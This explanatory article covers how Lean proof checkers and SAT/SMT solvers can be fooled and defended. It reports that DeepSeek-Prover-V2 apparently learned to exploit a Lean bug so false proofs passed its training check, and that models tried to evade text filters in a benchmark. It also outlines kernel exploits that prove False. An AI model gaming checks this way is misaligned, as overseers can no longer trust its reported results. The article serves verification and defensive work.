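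At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the large model had solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems. To their surprise, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one hadn't, for a total of 62, when it wrote proofs directly without first reasoning in words.

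The small model's proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that turns the size of a set into a natural number. Ren and colleagues described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and thought it helped the model with problems about finite sizes. They printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

Lean users discussed the paper in a Lean Zulip thread, Jiang's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025). On 1 May Wang Jingting noticed that both appendix proofs used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. `apply?` searches Mathlib for lemmas that fit the current goal and suggests them. If no suggestion finishes the goal, the tactic fills the gap with `sorry`, so that users still choosing a lemma don't get an extra error message. Rute added that one of the proofs didn't use most of the theorem's assumptions.

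Lean should have warned that these proofs used `sorry`, and the users took two days to work out why it hadn't. They first suspected the program that passes code to Lean and collects its messages. Another guess was that the hundreds of suggestions from `apply?` had crowded out the warning. Auguste Poiroux checked DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found no problems, but his test relied on the warning that Lean was failing to give. Pietro Monticone then pointed out that one of these proofs used `apply?` and was incomplete.

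On 3 May Thomas Zhu explained that the fault was in Lean itself, in versions up to 4.12. When `apply?` failed, it used a special kind of `sorry` that normally marks a place where Lean has already reported an error. Lean then suppresses further messages about the proof, so that one mistake doesn't produce a long list of errors. But `apply?` hadn't reported an error, so the user saw no message.

The trick also depended on `Cardinal.toNat`. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the proofs' use of `Cardinal.toNat` left it unclear which universe the sizes belonged to. This error kept Lean from adding the theorem to the environment, and `apply?` kept Lean from printing the error. Either problem alone would have been visible. In Lean 4.9.0, a simple false statement "proved" with only `apply?` produced the usual warning about `sorry`, and replacing `apply?` with an ordinary `sorry` in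 the original proofs revealed the universe error.

The kernel never received the theorems, so it hadn't accepted anything false. Patrick Massot therefore objected to calling this a soundness bug, and Rute, who had used the term, withdrew it. DeepSeek's own check was also at fault. Huajian Xin, a coauthor of the paper, said that the previous version of the prover had been tested by reading Lean's warning messages, and that V2 should have used the same method. Under that method, a proof passes if it produces no messages.

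Zhu at first thought the two halves of the trick had come together by chance. He changed his mind because the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` in unrelated problems, which suggested that training had rewarded the trick. This is plausible if training used the same faulty check. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 8,192 candidate proofs, 32 for each of 256 problems, and an earlier stage added accepted proofs directly to the training data.

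Rute and another user, Chris Bailey, wondered why the model didn't then use the trick everywhere, since it could "prove" anything that way. One possible reason is that both halves of the trick had to appear in the same proof, so the model would have found it less often than one that needs only a single command.

### Why the PutnamBench count fell from 49 to 47

DeepSeek's PutnamBench result later changed from 49 to 47. The two appendix proofs came from the small model and weren't among the large model's 49, so they don't account for the difference.

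George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, received the 49 proofs from DeepSeek and ran them through SafeVerify, a checker for untrusted proofs. They all passed. He then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found two with small errors that made them much too easy. He sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, and on 3 June he announced a new total of 47 out of 657. *Goedel-Prover-V2* also reports 47 for DeepSeek, and 86 for its own best model.

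The `apply?` bug affected the 13 extra problems. According to the user GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, DeepSeek's revised paper acknowledges that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Both invalid proofs and faulty statements therefore inflated the original total of 62.

The bug barely affected the miniF2F results. Only one of the 439 published proofs used `apply?`, and it was in the validation set, so the advertised 88.9% on the test set didn't change. DeepSeek later removed that proof and lowered the large model's validation score in one category from 18 out of 18 to 17. GasStationManager took this as evidence that the large model had exploited the bug too. The revised paper still describes the `Cardinal.toNat` pattern as absent from the large model's output, which is compatible with GasStationManager's conclusion because the miniF2F proof left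 a universe undetermined in another way.

### From compilation to SafeVerify

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Compiling the files would not have caught the bug, but listing each theorem's axioms would have, though only because Lean would have reported an error that the theorem didn't exist.

While investigating, Zhu also found a bug in Lean 4.19's command for listing axioms. An undetermined universe could make it report no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`, although compilation did print an error. Users therefore had to check the axiom list to find the problem in the older version, and the compiler's messages to find it in the newer one. Lean's developers have since fixed the command.

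The next stricter check is lean4checker, which reads the compiled file and sends its declarations through the kernel again. This catches theorems that someone inserted without a check or compiled with checking switched off. It normally treats imported files as correct, but has an option to recheck them too. Lean's developers recommend running it automatically whenever a project changes, partly because it also catches bugs in how Lean handles several proofs at once.

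But lean4checker has no information about which theorem the user wanted. Mario Carneiro pointed out in Rute's thread that an empty file would pass. DeepSeek's missing theorems and the altered version of 1 + 0 = 0, which is a valid proof of something else, would also pass.

To catch these cases, a checker must compare the submission with a trusted copy of the statement. Rob Lewis had already written an autograder that does this for student assignments, and *SafeVerify* does it for untrusted proofs in general. It takes two compiled files, a target in which `sorry` stands in for the proof and a submission that should contain the real proof. It replays both files through the kernel, then checks that every theorem and definition in the target appears in the submission with the same name and type. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the target left them open for the solver to fill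 in. Finally, it checks that the submission uses only the three standard axioms.

SafeVerify reported that the theorem was "not found in submission" when it checked DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof. It reported a mismatch for Xu's proof of √2 = 2 because the submitted theorem was really `2 = id 2`, where `id` returns its input.

SafeVerify's documentation also lists the tool's limitations. SafeVerify doesn't replay imported files, so a submission with several files could hide something in one of them. It doesn't protect against code that changes files during compilation; for that, the documentation suggests a sandbox, which limits what a program can do. It also can't easily detect features such as `implemented_by`, so the documentation suggests searching the source text for them.

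Text searches are a weak defence because the same feature can have several names and Lean lets users invent new notation. Rute recalled that AI developers had been surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms. In the benchmark FormalQualBench, models tried to evade text filters, and Comparator caught these attempts.

### How Comparator checks a proof

In May 2025 Rute proposed an official Lean tool for comparing a proof with a trusted statement. He wanted any failure of that tool to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, later built Comparator with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI.

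The user writes a file called Challenge that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The untrusted party supplies a file called Solution, with the same theorem and a full proof. The user also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes what happens next.

1. Comparator compiles Challenge in a sandbox. Code in the file can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build folder and to `/dev`, the system's folder for devices.
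2. A separate program, lean4export, writes the compiled declarations out in a simple format that other programs can read. It runs in a stricter sandbox, without permission to change the build folder.
3. Comparator compiles and exports Solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. The theorem must be the same in both, and so must every definition used in its statement, including the definitions behind those definitions. In Rute's example, one export would contain addition and the other multiplication. Comparator also compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.
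5. It goes through everything the proof depends on and rejects the proof if it finds an axiom that isn't on the list.
6. It replays the exported Solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also have the independent kernel nanoda check the proof.

Hostile code can run while Lean compiles the Solution, but it runs inside the sandbox. Afterwards, Comparator works only with the exported declarations and never loads the Solution's compiled file into its own memory.

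If all the steps succeed, the theorem in Solution is the one in Challenge, it uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel has accepted it. This holds only if Challenge and its imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and the user has not compiled Solution beforehand, since its code could already have altered Challenge. The current sandbox has a known bypass that Linux 7.1 is due to fix, and the documentation recommends a special launch command to block it. A kernel bug could still let a false theorem through.

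Comparator can also check solutions in which the solver must supply a definition. As with the blanks in olympiad statements, the solver may be able to supply one that only restates the question, so the documentation requires an additional reviewer, possibly a person, for all such solutions.

### A false proof that passed SafeVerify

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January 2026, contains a short file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's axiom list contained only `propext`, one of Lean's three standard axioms. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof, but Comparator rejected it.

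The kernel assumes that everything it receives was constructed by Lean's normal methods. Hanson broke this assumption by using low-level code to make an object that Lean treated as a natural number but that didn't represent any number. The kernel's fast arithmetic found that the object was neither greater than an ordinary number nor less than or equal to it. One of the two must be true of any natural number, so Hanson had a contradiction and could prove anything.

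SafeVerify did replay the proof through the kernel, but it loaded the compiled file directly into memory. This preserved the malformed object, so the kernel made the same mistake again. Comparator used lean4export, which wrote the object out as an ordinary number. After Comparator read that number back in, the contradiction was gone and the kernel rejected the proof.

GasStationManager released a fix for SafeVerify about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify was supposed to reject definitions that Lean marks as unsafe, and Hanson's file contained one. But SafeVerify checked for them after the replay, which omits them, so it never found any. The corrected version checks before the replay.

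Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, thought the malformed number was incidental. A compiled file contains references to places in memory, and he expected that a skilled attacker could write a file whose references point where they shouldn't. The kernel can't check every reference it follows, so the only consistent defence is not to load such files. SafeVerify still loads compiled files after the fix, so his argument applies to it too.

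GasStationManager thought the kernel should handle malformed numbers better. Böving replied that Lean is fast in everyday use because it is designed for well-meaning users, and that separate checkers exist for proofs from users who may not be well-meaning. He suspected that similar attacks would work on Rocq's kernel.

Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, doubted that anyone except AI companies needed this protection. He worried more about malicious code running on the computers of people who open and review Lean files. Hanson pointed out that his proof could in principle have earned rewards on TheoremMarketplace, a website that offers bounties for proofs and used SafeVerify to check them, though at the time the site paid only in play money.

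The tools differ in which problems they catch:

| Problem | Compilation | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem missing after a suppressed error | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Theorem added without a kernel check | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Notation or definitions changed in the submission | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Hanson's malformed number | Missed | Missed | Missed until the fix | Caught |
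| Code that changes trusted files during compilation | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the user adds a sandbox | Blocked if the sandbox works |

### What strict checking costs

A strict comparison can reject a valid proof because of a harmless difference in the statement. For example, extra definitions in the submission can change how Lean interprets a symbol such as `+`, so a checker may treat two versions of the theorem as different even though they mean the same thing. Rute raised this concern but gave no figures for how often it happens. He was willing to accept a few such rejections as long as no invalid proof passed.

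Carneiro suggested a more tolerant method. The user would define the statement under a name, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, and the kernel would check whether the submitted proof has that type. This check requires only definitional equality, so it would ignore many harmless differences. But Carneiro acknowledged that the method handles universes badly, and Rute found it awkward for problems where the solver must also supply a definition.

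Valid proofs can also fail because of the Lean version. A user called RexWang ran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19 instead of 4.9, and 73 failed, mostly because Mathlib had renamed theorems. The checker therefore has to work with the Lean version the prover used. SafeVerify has separate editions for the published proofs of several provers, and Comparator needs a version of lean4export that matches the project.

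Replay also takes time and memory. GasStationManager left SafeVerify running overnight to check DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs. One valid proof needed about 18 GB of memory and passed only on a larger machine. Those were short competition proofs, but a large project may depend on much of Mathlib. Bailey thought replaying everything made sense for a major result but was too slow for training an AI or grading exercises on a website.

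Rute proposed keeping a trusted compiled copy of the library for frequent checks and replaying everything only nightly or weekly. Carneiro agreed that a checker can skip the imports if someone checks them separately, but warned that an imported file can contain code that runs as soon as the checker loads the file.

GasStationManager advised AI companies to use the safest check their resources allowed during training, because correcting a prover after it has learned a trick wastes the computing time already spent. Companies can save computing time by compiling every candidate proof first and running the strict check only on those that pass. For example, if a quarter of the 8,192 candidates in one of DeepSeek's training rounds compiled, the strict check would run on about 2,000. The initial compilation would still need a sandbox, because hostile code can run at that stage.

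## Kernel bugs that let a false theorem through

Even Comparator relies on a kernel to check the proof itself. In July 2026 Lean's official kernel accepted a disproof of a famous conjecture because of a bug, and a second kernel accepted it too.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

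On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean reported that it used no axioms, and it passed the independent kernel nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug as Lean issue 14576. The same bug could equally have allowed a "proof" of the conjecture.

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2, dated the same day, includes it. The security researcher Jonathan Brossard then publicized the bug on a security mailing list. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), he incorrectly wrote on 2 August that no stable release had the fix yet. The bug is now listed in the public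 catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-72844, with a severity of 6.8 out of 10.

### The check that was missing

An inductive type is a type defined by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its members. The kernel has to check every such definition, because a badly formed one can make the logic contradictory. These two definitions are harmless, but the second has the shape that caused the trouble:

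```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (n : ℕ) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 7 → Tree
```

A member of `Tagged α n` is a member of α labeled with the number n. The constructor `mk` stores only the member of α, so the label exists only in the type. Programmers call n a phantom parameter for this reason. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because its constructor `node` takes a `Tree` wrapped inside another type.

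*The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily turns nested types into a group of types that refer to one another. For `Tree`, it makes an auxiliary copy of `Tagged` whose only constructor takes a `Tree`. The 7 doesn't appear in this copy because nothing that `mk` stores depends on n. The kernel checked the copy, so it never checked the 7 or anything else that might have been in its place.

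In ordinary code this did no harm, because the elaborator checks that 7 is a natural number. But a program running inside Lean can send a definition directly to the kernel, and the unchecked argument could then be ill-typed. For example, it could read a field from a value of one structure type as if the value had another type, like casting a pointer to the wrong struct in C. Once the kernel had accepted such a definition, an attacker could use the type confusion to prove False. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments. De Moura calls the bug an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

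Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026) acknowledge that Comparator alone gave no protection against this bug. Hanson's malformed number, described earlier, disappeared when lean4export wrote the proof to a file, but here the bad argument was part of the definition, so it survived the export. The kernel then skipped the same check during the replay.

### Why nanoda accepted it too

nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped. However, when an expression read a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify that the expression named the right structure. Kumar's proof had an expression of exactly this kind in the place where the official kernel didn't look.

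Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs became known at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

VulnCheck's vulnerability record, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), differs from the developers' account in attributing both mistakes to the official kernel. The developers' account better explains why the proof passed an old version of nanoda but not a current one.

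### Other routes to False in 2026

Lean's official kernel had let false proofs through before. In 2022, for example, a bug in its arithmetic let one through, but nanoda rejected it. In March 2026 Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof checkers for such bugs. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean (a Lean kernel written in Lean by Mario Carneiro) and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that some searches had received more expert advice than others, so the counts can't be used to rank the systems.

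VulnCheck lists every version before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to the Collatz bug, so the official kernel already had that bug in March, despite its zero result.

Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (issue 14484). When the kernel checks a function, it creates a temporary variable for the function's input and caches the variable's type. A finished definition must not refer to such a variable. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

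VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* describes the exploit. A program gets the kernel to create a temporary variable of type False, which is legitimate because a function may take a proof of False as input. The program then submits an opaque definition consisting only of that leftover variable. The kernel finds the variable's type in its cache before testing whether the variable still exists, and accepts a constant of type False. The error resembles using a pointer to a local variable after its function has returned.

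The program has to run in the same process as the kernel, so this bug didn't affect Comparator. Lean's notes for 4.32.1 (2026) date the fix to 22 July, six days before the Collatz fix, but VulnCheck lists 4.32.2 as the fixed version.

More fixes followed. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), dated 10 August, list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of the five also affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models. The release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), dated 21 August, describe the fixes.

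One of Selsam's routes involved reading data out of a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if one could contain the number 0 and another the number 1, a user who could read those numbers out could prove 0 = 1. To prevent this, the kernel tests whether a value's type is a proposition and, if it is, blocks reading data out of the value. When the kernel couldn't simplify the type far enough to tell, the test returned "no" instead of an error, and the kernel skipped the block. nanoda also accepted the false proof.

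Another exploit used the kernel's cache for definitional equality. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. For example, it may accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. The cache grouped expressions already found to be equal, so the kernel would accept a = c if it had tested the other two pairs first. Selsam's input used this dependence on test order to make the kernel generate a recursor (the function for recursion over an inductive type) whose type and computation rule disagreed. The kernel now also checks the recursors it generates, which it previously added unchecked.

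The remaining route was a memory error. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory once it is no longer needed. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make this 32-bit count overflow. The kernel could then use memory it had already freed, and the attacker could exploit this to prove False.

These bugs affected the kernels differently:

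| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Not affected, but an old version had a separate bug | Affected |
| Faulty test for propositions | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Equality cache | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Overflowing reference count | Not affected | Not reported |

### What a second kernel adds

In March 2026 de Moura argued for having several kernels. The reason, according to Lean's slides from June 2026, is that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Two programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to contain the same accidental mistake.

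De Moura argued in the postmortem that checking proofs with an independent kernel still works, even though two kernels had accepted the false Collatz proof, because the proof needed a different bug in each. Users do need current versions of both kernels. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", which de Moura attributed to how good AIs are at exploiting kernel bugs.

De Moura's reply is right about the Collatz proof, but it doesn't cover the faulty test for propositions. That single mistake was enough to get a false proof past both the official kernel and nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, might have rejected the proof, because it probably didn't have the bug.

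Checking a proof with two kernels protects less well against a search than against accidents, even if the kernels' bugs are unrelated. Suppose each kernel independently accepts one faulty proof in 10,000. Random faulty proofs would pass both about once in 100 million attempts. But a prover that has found a weakness in the first kernel can keep using it while varying the rest of the proof. If it can do this freely, it needs only about another 10,000 attempts to get past the second kernel, or 20,000 in total.

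The kernels must also have little code or design in common, or they can have the same bugs. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro says the code closely mirrors the official C++ kernel and reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found were in both. The two kernels even share the data structure for expressions. The memory error didn't affect nanoda, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime library.

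### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena, a website announced in January 2026, runs different kernels on the same tests. Each test is a file of exported declarations, which the kernel must accept if valid and reject if invalid. In February, *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) listed five checkers: the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, Breitner's own deliberately simple kernel, and an unfinished one in Python. There is also a series of small tests to help people who want to write their own kernel.

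The tests soon exposed a disagreement between kernels, because nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. Breitner conceded that nobody could prove False this way, but he wanted the kernels to agree. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, added the missing check within half an hour after James Hanson raised the issue on the forum.

Breitner also noted that it was unclear what an external checker has to do. One option is to treat the official kernel as the specification, including its odd behaviour in rare cases. This makes results easy to compare, but a test that takes its correct answer from the official kernel can't reveal a bug in that kernel.

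The Arena also tests only for errors that somebody has thought of. In February the three complete kernels passed all its tests, though not all in the same run. The official kernel already had the Collatz bug at that time. Each new exploit can become another test. Breitner offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in his simple kernel.

More kernels have appeared since. The June slides mention nanobruijn, also written in Rust, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one written in Vow, a new language meant for AI agents. The Vow kernel has accepted 54,475 declarations from Lean's core library, but it gives no verdict on declarations that use features it doesn't support, so it provides a second check only on the part of Lean it covers.

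### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, saw the Collatz affair as a reason to reconsider how much a kernel should do. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he acknowledged that Isabelle had also had soundness bugs, but criticized systems that keep proofs as objects, such as Lean and Rocq, for putting inductive types and recursion into the kernel.

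Isabelle and HOL Light build features such as recursive functions outside the kernel, using the kernel's few simple rules. If the code that builds a recursive function makes a mistake, it fails to produce the theorem it needs, but it can't make the kernel accept a false one. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

Lean's history partly supports this argument. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Lean 4's kernel added built-in arithmetic for large numbers, nested inductive types and a direct way to read fields from structures, mainly for speed. The 2022 bug was in the arithmetic, the Collatz bug was in the nested types, and the faulty test for propositions let users read a field they shouldn't have been able to. But Lean 3's clean record dates from before AI models searched kernels for bugs,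 so it may partly reflect a lack of searching.

A smaller kernel also has drawbacks. Lean users expect the kernel to evaluate recursive functions, which `decide` relies on, but HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation. A system that builds everything from simple rules must justify each step of such a calculation, which can be slow. Moving inductive types out of the kernel also would not have prevented the memory error, which was in the runtime library.

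### Proving a kernel correct

Researchers can try to prove that a kernel is correct instead of comparing it with others. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly for this purpose. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

Carneiro has verified its four central functions against formal rules for Lean's type theory. For example, if the equality test returns "true" for two well-typed expressions, they are definitionally equal. The proof still depends on some conjectures about the typing rules. One of them is that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro had published a proof of this conjecture, but it contained an error.

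The verification doesn't yet cover inductive types, reading fields from structures, or the function that adds new declarations. Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use the kernel without that function. The Collatz bug was in the treatment of inductive types, so lean4lean could contain it without contradicting anything Carneiro had proved.

A proof can also be about the right function but establish too weak a property. The equality cache accepted pairs that were equal in theory but that the test alone had missed. The harm came from results that changed over time, and a proof that every "true" result is correct wouldn't necessarily rule that out.

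The work nevertheless led Carneiro to a soundness bug in the official kernel. Lean stores a short summary with each expression that records, among other things, whether it contains unbound variables. While trying to prove that the kernel used this summary correctly, Carneiro noticed that the calculation could overflow. Lean then printed an error message but continued with the default value 0, which meant no unbound variables. In an expression nested about 17 million levels deep, the kernel could therefore miss a variable and conclude that two different universes were equal. Lean now crashes instead. The fix doesn't change the underlying definition, so Carneiro's proof still has to assume something about the calculation that isn't strictly true.

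Carneiro hopes that his proofs about lean4lean will also be strong evidence that the C++ kernel is correct, because the two programs do the same things in the same order. This similarity also makes them more likely to share bugs, so lean4lean is less useful as an independent check. The nanoda checker is more independent, but proofs about lean4lean apply to it less directly.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a similar project for Rocq. It formalizes Rocq's type theory in Rocq itself and includes a verified kernel. It has also uncovered a bug in Rocq. Its soundness proof assumes that calculations in the theory always terminate. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own soundness without further assumptions.

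Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, benefits from a much simpler logic. Its correctness proof covers the whole prover, down to the machine code, so it also rules out errors introduced by the compiler.

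## Certificates for SAT and SMT solver results

Candle's developers could verify a whole prover partly because HOL Light is small. *CaDiCaL 3.0* (Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaDiCaL, a widely used SAT solver, grew from 46,000 to 64,000 lines of C++ between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Its developers would have to update a correctness proof after every change. Solver developers mostly have the solver write a certificate instead, which is a record of why its answer is right, and check it with a much simpler program.

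A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether some choice of values makes it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays, strings or other data. Engineers use both to look for errors in hardware and software by asking for an input that makes the design misbehave. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists.

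A "satisfiable" answer is easier to check than an "unsatisfiable" one. When a solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns the values it found, and anyone can put them into the formula. "Unsatisfiable" means that every choice of values fails. With 100 Boolean variables there are more than 10³⁰ choices, too many to try, so the answer needs a proof.

### Wrong answers from real solvers

Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010), in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, ran leading SAT solvers on 30,000 random formulas. Of 13 solvers from the 2007 SAT Competition, six had defects. Five of those gave wrong answers, including PicoSAT, which had come second in the industrial category. Another, MiraXTv3, could give either answer on the same formula, depending on thread scheduling. Of 16 solvers from 2009, three had defects. None of the three gave a wrong verdict, but one sometimes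 returned values that didn't satisfy the formula. The tests could have missed wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, because the team didn't check these further when all the solvers agreed.

STORM, a testing tool for SMT solvers, builds formulas that are satisfiable by construction, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" is always wrong and no second solver is needed to confirm the error. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reports that STORM found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in three solvers.

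TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reduces a bug in the SMT solver cvc5 to the equation 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, modulo a very large prime. cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable" because it treated the left side as a two-digit binary number, which is at most 3. But nothing required w₀ and w₁ to be 0 or 1, and w₀ = 2, w₁ = 0 is a solution. The cvc5 team merged a fix on 27 February 2026, moving six lines of code so that cvc5 first checks that w₀ and w₁ are restricted to 0 or 1. TBTL found the bug while testing its verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The bug could have caused such a verifier to pass a flawed program as safe.

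Solvers can also wrongly answer "satisfiable". In March 2026 an AI agent drafted a bug report, Z3's *Soundness bug* (2026), about a new string solver on a development branch of Z3. In one test, the solver had to decide whether replacing the first "e" in some string with "a" can give "hello". It answered "satisfiable", but no such string exists. If the original string contains an "e", the result contains an "a", which "hello" doesn't. If it has no "e", the result has none either, but "hello" does. The agent recognized the error but explained it wrongly, arguing that the replacement can't produce the "l" in "hello", although the "l" could have been in the original string. Checking the solver's proposed string against the constraint would catch a mistake like this, because no string satisfies it.

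### A certificate worked by hand

SAT solvers usually work on a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables and negated variables. All the clauses have to be true at once. These four can't be, a small example from Pollitt and colleagues with letters in place of numbers:

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
```

A certificate lists further clauses, each of which the checker can confirm, and ends with the empty clause, which nothing can make true:

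```
5:  not x      using 4, 3
6:  y          using 5, 1
7:  (empty)    using 5, 6, 2
```

To confirm clause 5, the checker assumes that x is true. Clause 4 then forces y to be false by unit propagation, the rule that when all but one of the options in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. With x true and y false, clause 3 fails, so x must be false. To confirm clause 6, the checker assumes that y is false. Clause 5 makes x false, so clause 1 fails. The last line needs no assumption, because clauses 5 and 6 make x false and y true, which contradicts clause 2.

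A DRUP certificate lists only the new clauses and the old ones that the checker may delete to save memory. The numbers after "using" are hints that the LRAT format adds.

### Clauses that don't follow from the formula

Unit propagation can confirm only clauses that follow from the earlier ones, but solvers sometimes gain speed by adding clauses that don't. Suppose a formula contains these four:

```
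a or b      b or c      c or d      d or a
```

A solver can introduce a new variable n and replace them with:

```
n or a      n or c      b or not n      d or not n
```

This replaces four clauses with four, so the formula gets no smaller. But if each of ten variables occurs in a clause with each of ten others, the same trick replaces 100 clauses with 20.

The clause "n or a" doesn't follow from the original four, which are all true when b, c and d are true and a and n are false. Adding it is still safe, because n is a new variable that the solver can set to true. More generally, the DRAT format lets a solver add a clause containing p if, for every existing clause containing "not p", joining the two and leaving out "not p" gives a clause that is always true or that unit propagation can confirm. If some values satisfy the old formula but not the new clause, changing p to true then satisfies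 the new clause and keeps all the old ones true.

In the example, the certificate first adds "n or a" and "n or c", then a helper clause, "not a or not c or not n". Resolving the helper clause with "n or a" on n gives a clause that contains both "a" and "not a", so it is always true. Resolving it with "n or c" on n also gives a clause that is always true. Unit propagation can now confirm "b or not n", because if b is false and n is true, the original clauses force a and c to be true, which makes the helper clause false.

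A DRAT certificate therefore proves that the original formula is unsatisfiable, but not that every clause in the certificate follows from it.

### Verified checkers and the cost of checking

LRAT certificates include hints that name the clauses that force a value, so a checker can look them up instead of searching a possibly huge list. A checker that works this way can be simple enough to verify, and the developers of cake_lpr have verified theirs. If the solver writes DRAT, another program, such as DPR-trim, first works out the hints. Users of cake_lpr don't have to trust DPR-trim, because cake_lpr rejects a step whose hints don't work.

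According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), the competition required certificates in some of its 2013 tracks and made DRAT the only certificate format in 2014. A few certificates that year exceeded 100 GB. In 2026, solvers in all tracks must print the values they find for satisfiable formulas, but only the Main track requires certificates for unsatisfiable ones. SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists four verified checking pipelines, including cake_lpr and CakePB, which checks proofs based on inequalities between sums of true-or-false variables. A single wrong answer or incorrect certificate disqualifies a solver, under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

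Pollitt and colleagues measured the cost on the 400 formulas from the 2025 competition. The table gives the number of formulas that each solver proved unsatisfiable within 5,000 seconds, first without a certificate and then with the time for writing and checking one included:

| Solver | Without certificates | With checked certificates |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL 3.0 | 170 | 166 |
| Kissat (2024 winner) | 168 | 146 |
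| AE-Kissat-MAB (2025 winner) | 164 | 138 |
| CaDiCaL 2.0 | 153 | 152 |

CaDiCaL writes LRAT, which takes almost no time to check. Kissat writes DRAT, and checking that can take more than 100 times as long as solving. CaDiCaL 2.0 therefore comes last without certificates but beats both competition winners with them. The table's second column uses unverified checkers. Switching to the verified checker cake_lpr left the totals for CaDiCaL 3.0 and Kissat unchanged, so the extra assurance had very little effect on performance on these formulas.

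Checking can also run alongside the solver, which avoids storing huge files. SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) announces a method for doing this when many computers work together on a changing series of formulas.

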